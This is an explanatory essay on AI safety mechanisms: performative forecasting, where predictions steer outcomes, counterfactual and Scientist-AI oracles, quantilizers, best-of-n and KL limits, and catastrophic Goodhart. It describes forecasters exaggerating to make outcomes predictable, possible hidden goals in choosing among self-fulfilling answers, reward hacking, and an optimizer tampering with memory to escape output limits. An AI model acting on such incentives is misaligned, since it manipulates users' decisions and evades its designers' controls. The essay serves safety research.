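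Economists argued about whether such a number exists long before there were machine-learning systems. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts are generally impossible because they can negate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered with fixed-point theorems from topology. Simon was writing about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

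For a single probability, the argument can be shown on a graph of the event's actual chance against the announced chance. The curve starts at or above 0% on the left and ends at or below 100% on the right. If it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where the two chances are equal. This holds for self-defeating forecasts too, because a falling curve also meets the diagonal.

There may be no accurate forecast if the actual chance of an event jumps as the forecast changes. Suppose the central bank promises support whenever the printed chance of a run is above 50%. With support, the actual chance is 20%, and without it 60%. Any forecast of 50% or less is too low, and any forecast above 50% is too high. Drawing at random between forecasts, rather than between outcomes, helps. If the newspaper prints "50%" in three months out of four and "50.1%" in the other, runs happen in half of all months,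 which almost exactly matches the average forecast.

Perdomo shows that randomized forecasts of this kind always exist, however people react to them, and that an algorithm can find them efficiently using observed outcomes. But these forecasts are less informative than they sound. In the central bank example, a run follows a forecast of 50% in 60% of cases and a forecast of 50.1% in only 20%. The forecasts count as calibrated only under tests that treat nearly equal forecasts in almost the same way.

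Perdomo also gives a case in which a calibrated forecast is about as inaccurate as possible. The event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. Randomly choosing between forecasts of 50% and very slightly more is calibrated, but its average squared error is 1/4, the largest that any fixed forecast would have. Always forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber*, a 2021 paper on the same problem, had found that methods for reaching self-consistent forecasts can end up at the forecast with the largest error of this kind.

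Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should use its power to steer outcomes. This is a reasonable aim in medicine or education, where people make predictions in order to change what happens. But when people consult an AI system because it has no aims, its designers want to avoid this behaviour.

### Why rewarding accuracy can reward exaggeration

Perdomo and colleagues call a published forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes it produced. They call it performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself produce. As *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out, stability concerns data the forecaster already has, while optimality involves a counterfactual comparison with data from forecasts nobody made.

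Scoring the bank forecasts with a quadratic rule shows how much these standards differ. The forecaster's penalty is (1 − *p*)² if there is a run and *p*² if there is not. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who can't affect the event minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes.

Suppose the newspaper now prints the probability itself, and depositors react along the same straight line as before, so the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.85*p*. The only self-consistent forecast is again 67%, with an expected penalty of 0.22. If the forecaster prints "100%", a run follows 95% of the time and her expected penalty is only 0.05, the lowest she can get. She therefore reports more certainty than she has, because doing so makes the bank easier to predict.

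The exaggeration is milder when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. In a version of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is self-consistent. By their formula, the best-scoring forecast is about 83%, but that forecast makes the chance of heads only 77%.

Drawing the answer at random does not correct this kind of distortion. If developers score a system on outcomes that its own forecasts have influenced, training can push its forecast for "run" to 100%, and then every draw gives "run".

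One might hope that a better scoring rule would solve the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for one. They take self-consistency as their standard of honesty, because people can rely on such a forecast when they make plans. Their results are mostly discouraging:

- For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. This happens even when the world dampens the forecaster's influence.
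- If reactions vary smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it rules out some outcome entirely.
- With two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, some scoring rule makes the error as small as one likes.
- With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this.

The rules that work for two outcomes are also impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A network trained with such a rule might learn little about the probabilities that carry small rewards.

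They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with randomly generated linear reactions to the forecast. Across 948 completed runs, the best-scoring report was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. That is large enough to matter, but we can't infer from the simulation how large the errors would be for a real forecaster, whose influence may be much weaker.

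The same difficulty arises when a decision-maker asks for a forecast for each possible action and takes the action that looks best. Forecasts for the other actions are never tested, so a forecaster can misreport them to influence the choice. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites an earlier result that the decision-maker can get accurate forecasts by choosing at random, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. Randomizing keeps the forecaster honest because any forecast might be tested, but the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes avoiding this by having several predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

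Another suggestion, from Oesterheld and colleagues, is to stop rewarding the forecaster for changing outcomes. The training procedure holds the outcome probabilities fixed, finds the best forecast for them, lets people react, and then repeats. Under suitable conditions, this converges to a self-consistent forecast. If several exist, which one the system reaches depends on the starting point and other accidents, not on a search for the best score.

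### Who picks when several answers are self-consistent?

Heitzig gives an example in which the choice matters a great deal. A founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. If the system announces 10%, money and effort fall and the chance really is 10%. If it announces 90%, everyone commits and the chance really is 90%. An announcement of 80% is also self-consistent but unstable, because reactions to a slightly lower number pull the chance towards 10%, and reactions to a slightly higher number pull it towards 90%.

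Calibration doesn't determine which number to report, and the quadratic rule doesn't help much. With an honest report, its expected penalty is the same, 0.09, at 10%, where the startup will probably fail, and at 90%, where it will probably succeed. The penalty rises to 0.16 at 80% because success is harder to predict there.

Oesterheld and colleagues find a similar bias in their own bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Even under the special rules that make two-outcome forecasts nearly honest, a score-maximizing forecaster prefers either 10% or 90%. So a forecaster can be almost perfectly honest and still have a strong incentive to bring about one future over another. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about this worry. In it, a company discovers that its prediction machine's accuracy doesn't determine which self-fulfilling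 prophecies it will make.

Publishing draws instead of the probability would avoid part of the problem. If investors see only "success" or "failure", there is just one self-consistent probability, unless they follow the headline exactly. But the founder asked for a probability, and she learns less from a one-word answer. An investor who could ask the system a hundred times could also estimate the probability well and react to that instead.

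Heitzig proposes removing the system's choice but keeping its influence. He argues that people consult an oracle because they want the answer to change what they do, so influence is not itself a fault. He worries that any leeway in choosing among self-consistent answers could serve a hidden goal, such as favoring worlds that are easy to predict. His oracle therefore reports a set of probabilities according to a rule that its designers fix in advance.

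A set needs its own definition of self-consistency. Heitzig first considers requiring only that, once the system has announced the set, the event's actual probability lies inside it. This is too weak, since the set of all probabilities from 0% to 100% always qualifies. It also leaves a choice, because a set containing only 10% qualifies, and so does one containing only 90%. He therefore takes into account that readers may narrow the answer down and act on the part they find most convincing. If *f*(*C*′) is the chance of the event when people act on the set *C*′, the announced set *C* has to satisfy

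*C* = { *f*(*C*′) : *C*′ is a subset of *C* }.

Every way of narrowing the answer must then lead to a probability in the answer, and every probability in the answer must come from some way of narrowing it. The subsets include the empty set. Heitzig interprets the reaction to the empty set as what happens if the oracle refuses to answer, and uses this as the baseline. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that a smallest solution always exists. The oracle reports this solution, called the least fixed point.

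If we allow only unbroken intervals as answers, the calculation becomes simple under some further assumptions. For a founder whose reactions to single numbers follow Heitzig's formula, it goes as follows:

1. Start with the chance of success if the oracle declines to answer, which is 40%.
2. Calculate the chance if it announced 40%, which is 31%.
3. Calculate the chance if it announced 31%, which is 23%, and continue in the same way. The numbers approach 10%.
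4. Report the whole range, from 10% to 40%.

Heitzig proves that this interval is the smallest self-consistent one if three conditions hold. First, the reaction to a single announced number changes continuously with that number. Second, a higher announced chance never lowers the actual chance. Third, announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the span of reactions to the single numbers in it. The second condition excludes many warnings, because people often issue them hoping that a high number will lead somebody to prevent the event. A smallest self-consistent set still exists in those cases, but it need not be the interval from the baseline to an equilibrium.

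His own startup example breaks the third condition. Ambiguity unsettles the founder, so a wide range pulls her chances back towards 40%. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest self-consistent set covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%, which would be an awkward answer to give a founder.

More importantly, neither version of the answer includes 80% or 90%. Heitzig concedes that the baseline can determine his rule's answer. Here the calculation starts at 40%, below the tipping point at 80%, so it never reaches the optimistic outcomes. For the interval version, he defends the omission on the grounds that someone who starts at the baseline and keeps asking would not reach them either. He also offers a variant that must contain every self-consistent single number. In the startup example, its answer is 10% to 90%, which treats the possible futures equally but gives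 the founder little guidance.

The capture also makes the answer sensitive to small changes in the baseline, which is the estimate of what happens if the oracle stays silent. Under the conditions of the interval theorem, a baseline of 79% would lead the oracle to report 10% to 79%, while a baseline of 81% would lead it to report 81% to 90%. A difference of two percentage points would turn a discouraging answer into an excellent one. The rule doesn't let the system choose among finished answers, but the result depends heavily on the estimates that go into it, and a system with a hidden preference could distort those instead.

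The estimates are also hard to check. Applying the rule requires knowing how people would react to many hypothetical announcements, but we can observe only their reaction to the one the oracle makes. Heitzig lists this among his open questions. The theorems show that a canonical answer exists and how to calculate it from known reactions, but they don't show that an AI system could learn those reactions.

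### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

An older approach is the counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017, *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*). *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a mechanism in this design occasionally erases the answer before users can see it, and the oracle always predicts what would happen in that case. If developers score only the erased answers, no answer can score better by persuading a reader.

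For the bank, the counterfactual forecast is 20%, the chance of a run with nothing printed. Using this forecast removes the system's incentive to cause runs, but the system can still influence them. If the newspaper draws a headline from that forecast, runs happen 27% of the time, as in the first row of the table.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual forecast describes the wrong world. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this answer" is false. If a founder reads "40%" and shares it with her investors, her chance falls to 31% under the startup formula. The objection is serious if she needs a number for her business plan.

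For warnings, the counterfactual question is often the right one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to become self-negating. An engineer who asks whether a dam will fail wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the answer, so that the dam can be repaired if necessary. A 2% forecast that assumes repairs will be made is self-consistent only if people still make them after reading it. It isn't self-consistent if the low number reassures people and they skip the repairs that a more alarming number would have prompted.

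Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information an answer can carry. A short answer leaves less room for a persuasive argument or hidden instructions, but it can still make itself true. In the bank example, the choice between "run" and "no run" carries one bit and still moves the chance of a run from 10% to 95%.

For the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead require the Predictor to treat a released answer as an intervention. In the bank example, one could ask for the probability of a run if the system released "run", and again if it released "no run". A good Predictor would answer 95% to the first question and 10% to the second. The training data and the prior determine each answer, so the Predictor doesn't have to find a self-consistent number or choose between several.

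A hypothetical headline counts as an intervention, so it may change the Predictor's estimates of what depositors will do next, but not its estimate of whether the bank was already in trouble. Bengio and colleagues suggest building small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and including the results in the training data. Since the Predictor's released answers never feed back into its training, it can predict that the answer "run" would cause a run without being rewarded for causing one.

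Self-consistency comes back when the system has to release something. Bengio and colleagues write the condition as

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃*(*y* | *x*) = *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's estimate for a statement *y* in context *x*, *Q̃* is the answer that the system releases, and "do" marks an intervention. In words, the Predictor should still endorse the released number *q* after taking into account the effects of releasing it. If several numbers qualify, the Scaffold picks one by written rules that people can audit. If none does, it can release the number that comes closest.

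Whether this works depends on how well a trained network can answer questions about headlines that nobody prints. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training questions as being about how probable an event would be "if you were to output *q*", for different values of *q*, even though the system might give another answer. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem. The newspaper prints at most one headline about the bank each month, so at least one of the Predictor's two estimates can't be checked against an outcome.

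## How much can partial selection raise the chance of harm?

The newspaper could also use a quantilizer, a compromise between drawing an answer and always printing the highest-scoring one. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the problem the method addresses. A system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash if nobody thought to include crashes in its score.

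### Drawing from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a score and a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a definition that amounts to three steps:

1. Rank the answers by score, with the best first.
2. Go down the list until the base probabilities add up to *q*. If the last answer would take the total above *q*, count only part of its probability.
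3. Draw one of these answers. Each one's chance is the probability counted for it in step 2, divided by *q*.

Suppose the four films from earlier are scored by extra tickets at the arts cinema. If *q* is 1/4, the documentary and the thriller, each with a probability of 1/8, make up the whole top quarter, so the system names each of them half the time. If *q* is 1/5, the top fifth includes all of the documentary's 1/8 but only 3/40 from the thriller, so the system names the documentary 62.5% of the time and the thriller 37.5%.

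When *q* is 1, the quantilizer draws from the base distribution, and its answers lead to 42.5 extra ticket sales on average. When *q* is 1/4, the average is 160. At 1/8 or below, it always names the documentary, as argmax would, which leads to 300 extra sales. In general, as *q* goes to 0, the quantilizer approaches argmax over the answers that the base distribution could produce.

### Why the expected cost rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*

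Step 3 divides by *q*, and step 2 never counts more than an answer's full base probability. So for every answer *a*,

*s(a)* ≤ *p(a)* / *q*,

where *p(a)* and *s(a)* are its probabilities before and after selection. The density ratio is therefore at most 1/*q*. Now let *c(a)* be the cost of an answer, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and suppose that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by *c(a)* and adding up over all answers gives

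Σ *s(a)* *c(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p(a)* *c(a)*.

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of drawing directly from the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% can have at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% can have at most 100 times. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which answers are harmful or how harmful they are.

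Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best policy under this bound. If a policy gives some answer a density ratio above 1/*q*, and the whole cost lies on that answer, the expected cost rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*. The designer doesn't know where the cost lies, so a policy can meet the bound for every possible cost only if all its density ratios are at most 1/*q*. Among the policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest average score because it raises the top-ranked answers to the cap and continues down the list until the probability runs out.

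The guarantee depends on drawing the answer at random. If a rule always gives the same answer *a*, its density ratio for that answer is 1/*p(a)*, where *p(a)* is the answer's base probability. For a particular page of text, that probability may be far below one in a trillion. Always picking the answer at the 95th percentile, as a reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested, would therefore give up the protection even though it avoids the most extreme score. *When to use quantilization* makes the same point about rules that subtract a penalty for unusual answers and then choose the highest total, because these rules also tend to settle on a single answer, whose hidden harm has no limit.

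A related worry is that a system aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer to do its task, since maximizing is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is very rare in its base distribution. The bound applies to building a maximizer as it does to any other answer.

### The matching bound for best-of-*n*

In practice, developers more often use best-of-*n*: they draw *n* answers and keep the one that scores highest. An answer can be kept only if it is among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its base probability. The density ratio is therefore at most *n*. By the same proof as before, the expected harm is at most *n* times that of a single draw, so best-of-*n* has the same worst-case guarantee as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

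Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability when no two answers have the same score:

*s(a)* = *F(a)*ⁿ − *F*⁻*(a)*ⁿ,

where *F(a)* is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻*(a)* is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that none of the *n* draws beats *a*, and the second removes the cases in which they all fall short of it.

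Suppose one answer in a million is harmful and it scores higher than all the others. Best-of-100 then returns it with a probability of about one in ten thousand, which is the full factor of 100. The factor is smaller if the harmful answer scores lower. When every answer is individually rare, best-of-*n* multiplies the probability of an answer that beats a fraction *u* of the others by about *n u*ⁿ⁻¹. With *n* = 100, this factor exceeds 1 only for answers in about the top 4.5%. Best-of-*n* is therefore more dangerous than a single draw when harmful answers score near the top, but it can be safer when they have middling scores, because it almost never selects them.

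Researchers usually describe the strength of best-of-*n* by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the base distribution. This is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the answers that the procedure actually gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If scores are continuous, the winner's rank *u* behaves like the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages −1/*n*. The divergence is then

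ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For best-of-*n* with *n* = 100, the divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (5.2 bits). A quantilizer with *q* = 1/100 multiplies the probability of every answer it might give by 100, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. But its answers are at the 99.5th percentile on average, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound when answers are discrete, though many papers used it as if it were exact. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the second scores higher. Best-of-*n* gives the second answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at *n* = 100 and grows without limit. The actual divergence stays bounded because, after the first few draws, further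 draws mostly repeat earlier answers.

The same happens with the films. Best-of-100 by ticket sales picks the documentary almost every time, which comes to 3 bits, as with argmax. The formula is usually accurate for long texts, because the same text rarely comes up twice. Beirami and colleagues prove a bound that puts the error at *n* = 100 below 0.02 nats if no answer has a probability above one in a million.

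### When the bound is too weak to help

The bound is the base distribution's expected harm multiplied by 1/*q*, so it rules nothing out if that harm is already high. If one in fifty answers from the base distribution causes a disaster, the bound on the probability of disaster for a quantilizer with *q* = 1% is 200%.

Partial selection can also fail to help when disasters are rare, because good answers may be rare too. Suppose an engineer asks for a bridge design, and the base distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely designs. Of these, 9,900 are ordinary and score 1 point, 90 are good and score 10, and 10 exploit a gap in the scoring and score 11. Each of those 10 would also do 50 points of damage that the score leaves out.

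| Fraction *q* | Ordinary | Good | Harmful | Average score | Average score minus hidden damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (plain draw) | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 11.0 | −39.0 |

When *q* is 10%, the quantilizer still returns mostly ordinary designs, but at 0.1% only the harmful ones are left. The engineer would like *q* to be about 1%, but to choose that value she would need to know roughly how many harmful designs there are. She can't tell from the average score, because it keeps rising as *q* falls.

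Harmful designs also reach the cap in every row, because they score highest. As long as *q* is at least 1%, good designs outnumber harmful ones by nine to one, as in the base distribution, because a quantilizer removes low-scoring answers without changing the proportions among those it keeps. If there were 10 good designs and 90 harmful ones, the 1% quantilizer would return a harmful design 90% of the time, and no other *q* would separate the two better. If only harmful answers score well, the problem is the score, and any amount of selection by it raises the chance of harm.

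Best-of-100 has the same cap as the 1% quantilizer but does worse here. It returns a good design 54% of the time, an ordinary one 37% and a harmful one 10%. Its average score after subtracting the hidden damage is 2.0 points, compared with 5.1 for the quantilizer.

A variant is to draw from all answers that score within, for example, 10% of the maximum. For the bridge, this would keep only the good and the harmful designs, and the engineer wouldn't have to guess *q*. But if the harmful designs scored 20 instead of 11, the variant would keep only those, and nothing limits the variant's density ratio in advance. Another remedy is to ask for something modest and make sure that a safe way of achieving it exists. If the task is to make a single paperclip, with no credit for a second, and the system already has steel and tools, there are probably many safe plans similar to the obvious one. This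 remedy relies on the designers being right that the obvious plan is safe and will work.

The proof also requires that hidden harm is never negative, so the score may leave out harms but not benefits. Carey examines what happens without this condition. Suppose that in a base distribution of 1,000 equally likely answers, one would save 1,000 lives and another would kill 1,000 people, and the score includes neither effect. These effects average out to zero across the base distribution. But if the fatal answer is among the top ten by score and the life-saving one is not, a 1% quantilizer kills 100 people on average. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain drawing from the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either plain drawing or full maximization, and a quantilizer does worse.

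Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the agent's score differed from the designer's real aim. In one, a car had to climb a hill to reach a finish line, but it was scored on how far right it was at each moment. An agent trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. The other games involved a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward and a pinball player who could trap the ball. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations that ranked highly by the flawed score.

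The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three games, but only the strictest quantilizer for the hopping robot, with *q* = 0.01, did substantially better than simple imitation of all the demonstrations. In the car and pinball games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the theorem. These results show that an approximation can lose the small advantage that selection was supposed to bring. They don't contradict the theorem, because the networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution.

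### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short output?

Imagine a perfect optimizer that can communicate only *b* bits to the outside world. It picks the best strategy that it can describe in that many bits. Some critics of quantilizers argue that a quantilizer with *q* = 1/2ᵇ is nearly the same thing, so that log₂(1/*q*) measures the length of message the optimizer is allowed. The argument runs in both directions:

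- Suppose the base distribution picks strategies in roughly the way that random bits would write computer programs. A strategy that takes *b* bits to describe then has a probability of about 1/2ᵇ. Everything in the top 1/2ᵇ of the distribution must score at least as well as that strategy, so the quantilizer does at least as well as the optimizer.
- Now take a long list of strategies that a pseudo-random generator has drawn from the base distribution. One of the first few multiples of 2ᵇ entries is almost certainly in the top 1/2ᵇ. Stating its position on the list takes about *b* bits, so the optimizer can name it and do about as well as the quantilizer.

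Both directions hold to within a small constant number of bits. Thirty bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, are enough to select one strategy in a billion. The critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than limiting an AI's output, an approach safety researchers had already considered and found unsatisfactory.

One reply is that the result depends on the base distribution. If a robot tries to make coffee by drawing random motor commands, nearly all of them make it twitch, so *q* has to be tiny for the robot to do anything useful. Suppose instead that people have steered the robot by joystick and made coffee in about half of their attempts. A quantilizer that samples from the top quarter of a distribution trained on those attempts will do better than the average person. In the critics' terms, this is an optimizer that sends two bits, but the bits only choose which of four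 imitated human attempts the robot carries out.

Another reply is that two systems can get the same score but work differently inside. A powerful optimizer confined to two bits might search for other ways to affect the world, such as disturbing its computer's memory to change data it has no permission to write. A program that ranks human attempts and draws one of the best need not contain such an optimizer.

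The equivalence is compatible with Taylor's theorem. An optimizer that picks the best of four random human attempts makes any harm at most four times as likely as a single attempt would. The critics do show that the cap is valuable only for tasks that need little selection. If useful answers are one in a billion and harmful ones are one in a million, a quantilizer strict enough to find the useful ones has a cap of a billion, which doesn't rule out even certain harm.

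For the same reason, the system must not write its own base distribution. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* asks whether a clever system could fill the top of the list with thousands of slight variations on one dangerous plan. It could if it wrote the list itself. But if the base distribution comes from a separate model of what people would do, the variations share whatever probability that model assigns them, and the cap applies to their total.

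### Why a limit on KL divergence allows more harm

Developers who train a language model on human feedback usually limit its KL divergence from the base model rather than its largest density ratio. They do this by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the divergence. A density ratio of at most *n* guarantees a divergence of at most ln *n*, but the reverse doesn't hold. Divergence is an average, so a policy can keep it low while making a few answers enormously more likely, as long as it gives those answers only occasionally.

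Suppose a harm has a base probability of one in a million, and a policy causes it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves exactly like the base distribution. The density ratio for the harm is 10,000, but the policy's divergence from the base distribution is only 0.08 nats. The divergence of best-of-100 is about forty times as large, yet best-of-100 can raise the probability of this harm to at most one in ten thousand.

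A limit on the chi-squared divergence is intermediate in strictness. This divergence is the average density ratio over the selected answers, minus 1. Because it averages the ratio rather than its logarithm, very large ratios count for much more. The following figures are the highest probability that a one-in-a-million harm could reach if a designer set each limit at the level of best-of-100.

| What the designer limits | Level for best-of-100 | Highest possible probability of the harm |
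| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest density ratio | 100 | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 49 | 0.7% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 31% |

Whether a trained policy would use this freedom depends on how much it would gain by doing so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the gain can be unlimited. They write the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error, and consider how the error is distributed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Insurance losses and financial returns are often heavy-tailed, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

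When the error is heavy-tailed, some policy provably achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy raises the total probability of errors above a very high threshold *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. This adds roughly *c* or more to the average reward. As *t* grows, the policy changes its behaviour less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

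Suppose the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds more than 10 points to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds more than 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, so almost all of the gain is error. A cap of 100 on the density ratio would limit the probability of an error above 1,000 to at most one in ten million, which rules out both policies.

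Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the policy ends up no better than the base model, not necessarily that it does damage.

A cap on the density ratio doesn't guarantee useful answers either. Kwa and colleagues also study a system that draws from the base distribution but accepts only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to quantilizing. They assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value falls back to what it was without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. So when errors are heavy-tailed, a very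 strict quantilizer loses its protection against harm without producing better answers on average.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, the networks that score answers in this kind of training, to see which case applies in practice. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and its rewards looked approximately normally distributed. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have gained 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of 13 nats, which is very little for so large a divergence. This suggests light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

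Even when errors have light tails, strict selection can fail if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the reward is right on average at every level of true value, but errors occur only among mediocre answers. The highest rewards then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their reward, and strict selection brings the average true value back to zero. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why strong optimization against reward models made answers worse in earlier experiments.

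Developers could instead cap the reward, which would rule out heavy tails altogether. But if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a clipped reward gives the system no incentive to pursue the largest gains or avoid the largest losses.

### How strict should the selection be?

Recent theorists mostly accept that some selection helps and too much hurts, and they try to find the turning point. In the bridge example, best-of-*n* is most likely to return a good design at around *n* = 255, where the chance is about 70%. By *n* = 1,000 the chance has fallen to 37%, and the other 63% of the time it returns a harmful design. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. It also notes that as selection gets stronger, true reward may instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

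Two 2025 papers, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law* (which drops the assumption of independent errors) and *Take Goodhart Seriously*, classify what happens as a system selects an ever smaller top fraction. When the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, selection stays useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, the score first becomes unrelated to the goal among the top answers, and then further selection makes the expected goal worse. These results describe the limit of extreme selection, so they don't establish whether *q* = 1% is already too strict.

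*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose reward function imperfectly describes what people want. Unless the description contains an astronomical amount of information, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will cause a catastrophe. But for any description length, some reward function makes an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities useful. The theorem proves that such a reward function exists, but finding it is harder.

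*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that as *n* grows, best-of-*n* eventually selects answers that the reward model overrates. In that analysis, best-of-*n* often falls short of the best possible result even when *n* is well chosen. The paper proposes a cautious rule whose guarantee does not get worse as *n* grows. The rule uses the chi-squared divergence to discourage answers that are rare in the base distribution.

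Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, attribute that shortfall to how the earlier paper measured success. They argue that average true reward means little when people only say which of two answers they prefer. If success means winning such comparisons, best-of-*n* is optimal with a well-chosen *n*, though it still exploits errors when *n* is large. Their remedy, which is close to a quantilizer, penalizes a policy by the total probability it places on answers in excess of *M* times their base probability, for a chosen *M*. A policy that keeps every density ratio at or below *M* incurs no penalty. If a policy exceeds that limit, the probability of a harm is at most *M* times its base probability plus the total excess.

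*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the strictness of selection for each question according to the candidates' scores. A KL penalty leads to weights that grow exponentially with the score, while a chi-squared penalty leads to weights that grow only in proportion to it. The method moves between the two, selecting aggressively when high scores are rare and cautiously when the scores have a heavy tail. Because the scores have an upper limit, a heavy tail here means that many candidates score near the maximum. The paper reports better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

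These methods aim for better answers on average, and they use the score itself or assumptions about its typical error to estimate how far to trust the score. Taylor's bound assumes much less, because it covers any non-negative cost, including one that no reward model has measured, but it applies to a single selection. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to decisions with many steps by penalizing costs across the whole sequence.

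## Does a question that names a goal turn the draw into a choice?

A quantilizer needs a score and a cutoff, which a designer adds to the draw. A user can cause the same kind of selection through the wording of a question alone. Suppose the owner of the arts cinema asks for "a plan that filled every seat for a year". The system still draws its answer at random, but only from plans that worked.

### Drawing a plan on the condition that it worked

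Let *p(a)* be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, which here is the distribution of plans that people might write for a cinema. Let *w(a)* be the chance that the plan works, according to the system, and let *W* be the average of *w(a)* over the base distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability of plan *a* given that it worked is

*s(a)* = *p(a)* *w(a)* / *W*.

The density ratio is therefore *w(a)* / *W*. No plan has more than a 100% chance of working, so the ratio is at most 1/*W*.

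A procedure called rejection sampling gives exactly the same distribution:

1. Draw a plan from the base distribution.
2. Simulate what happens when the cinema follows it.
3. Return the plan if it works in the simulation. Otherwise discard it and start again.

This takes 1/*W* attempts on average, and no step compares one plan with another. A system that has learned the conditional distribution directly needs only one query.

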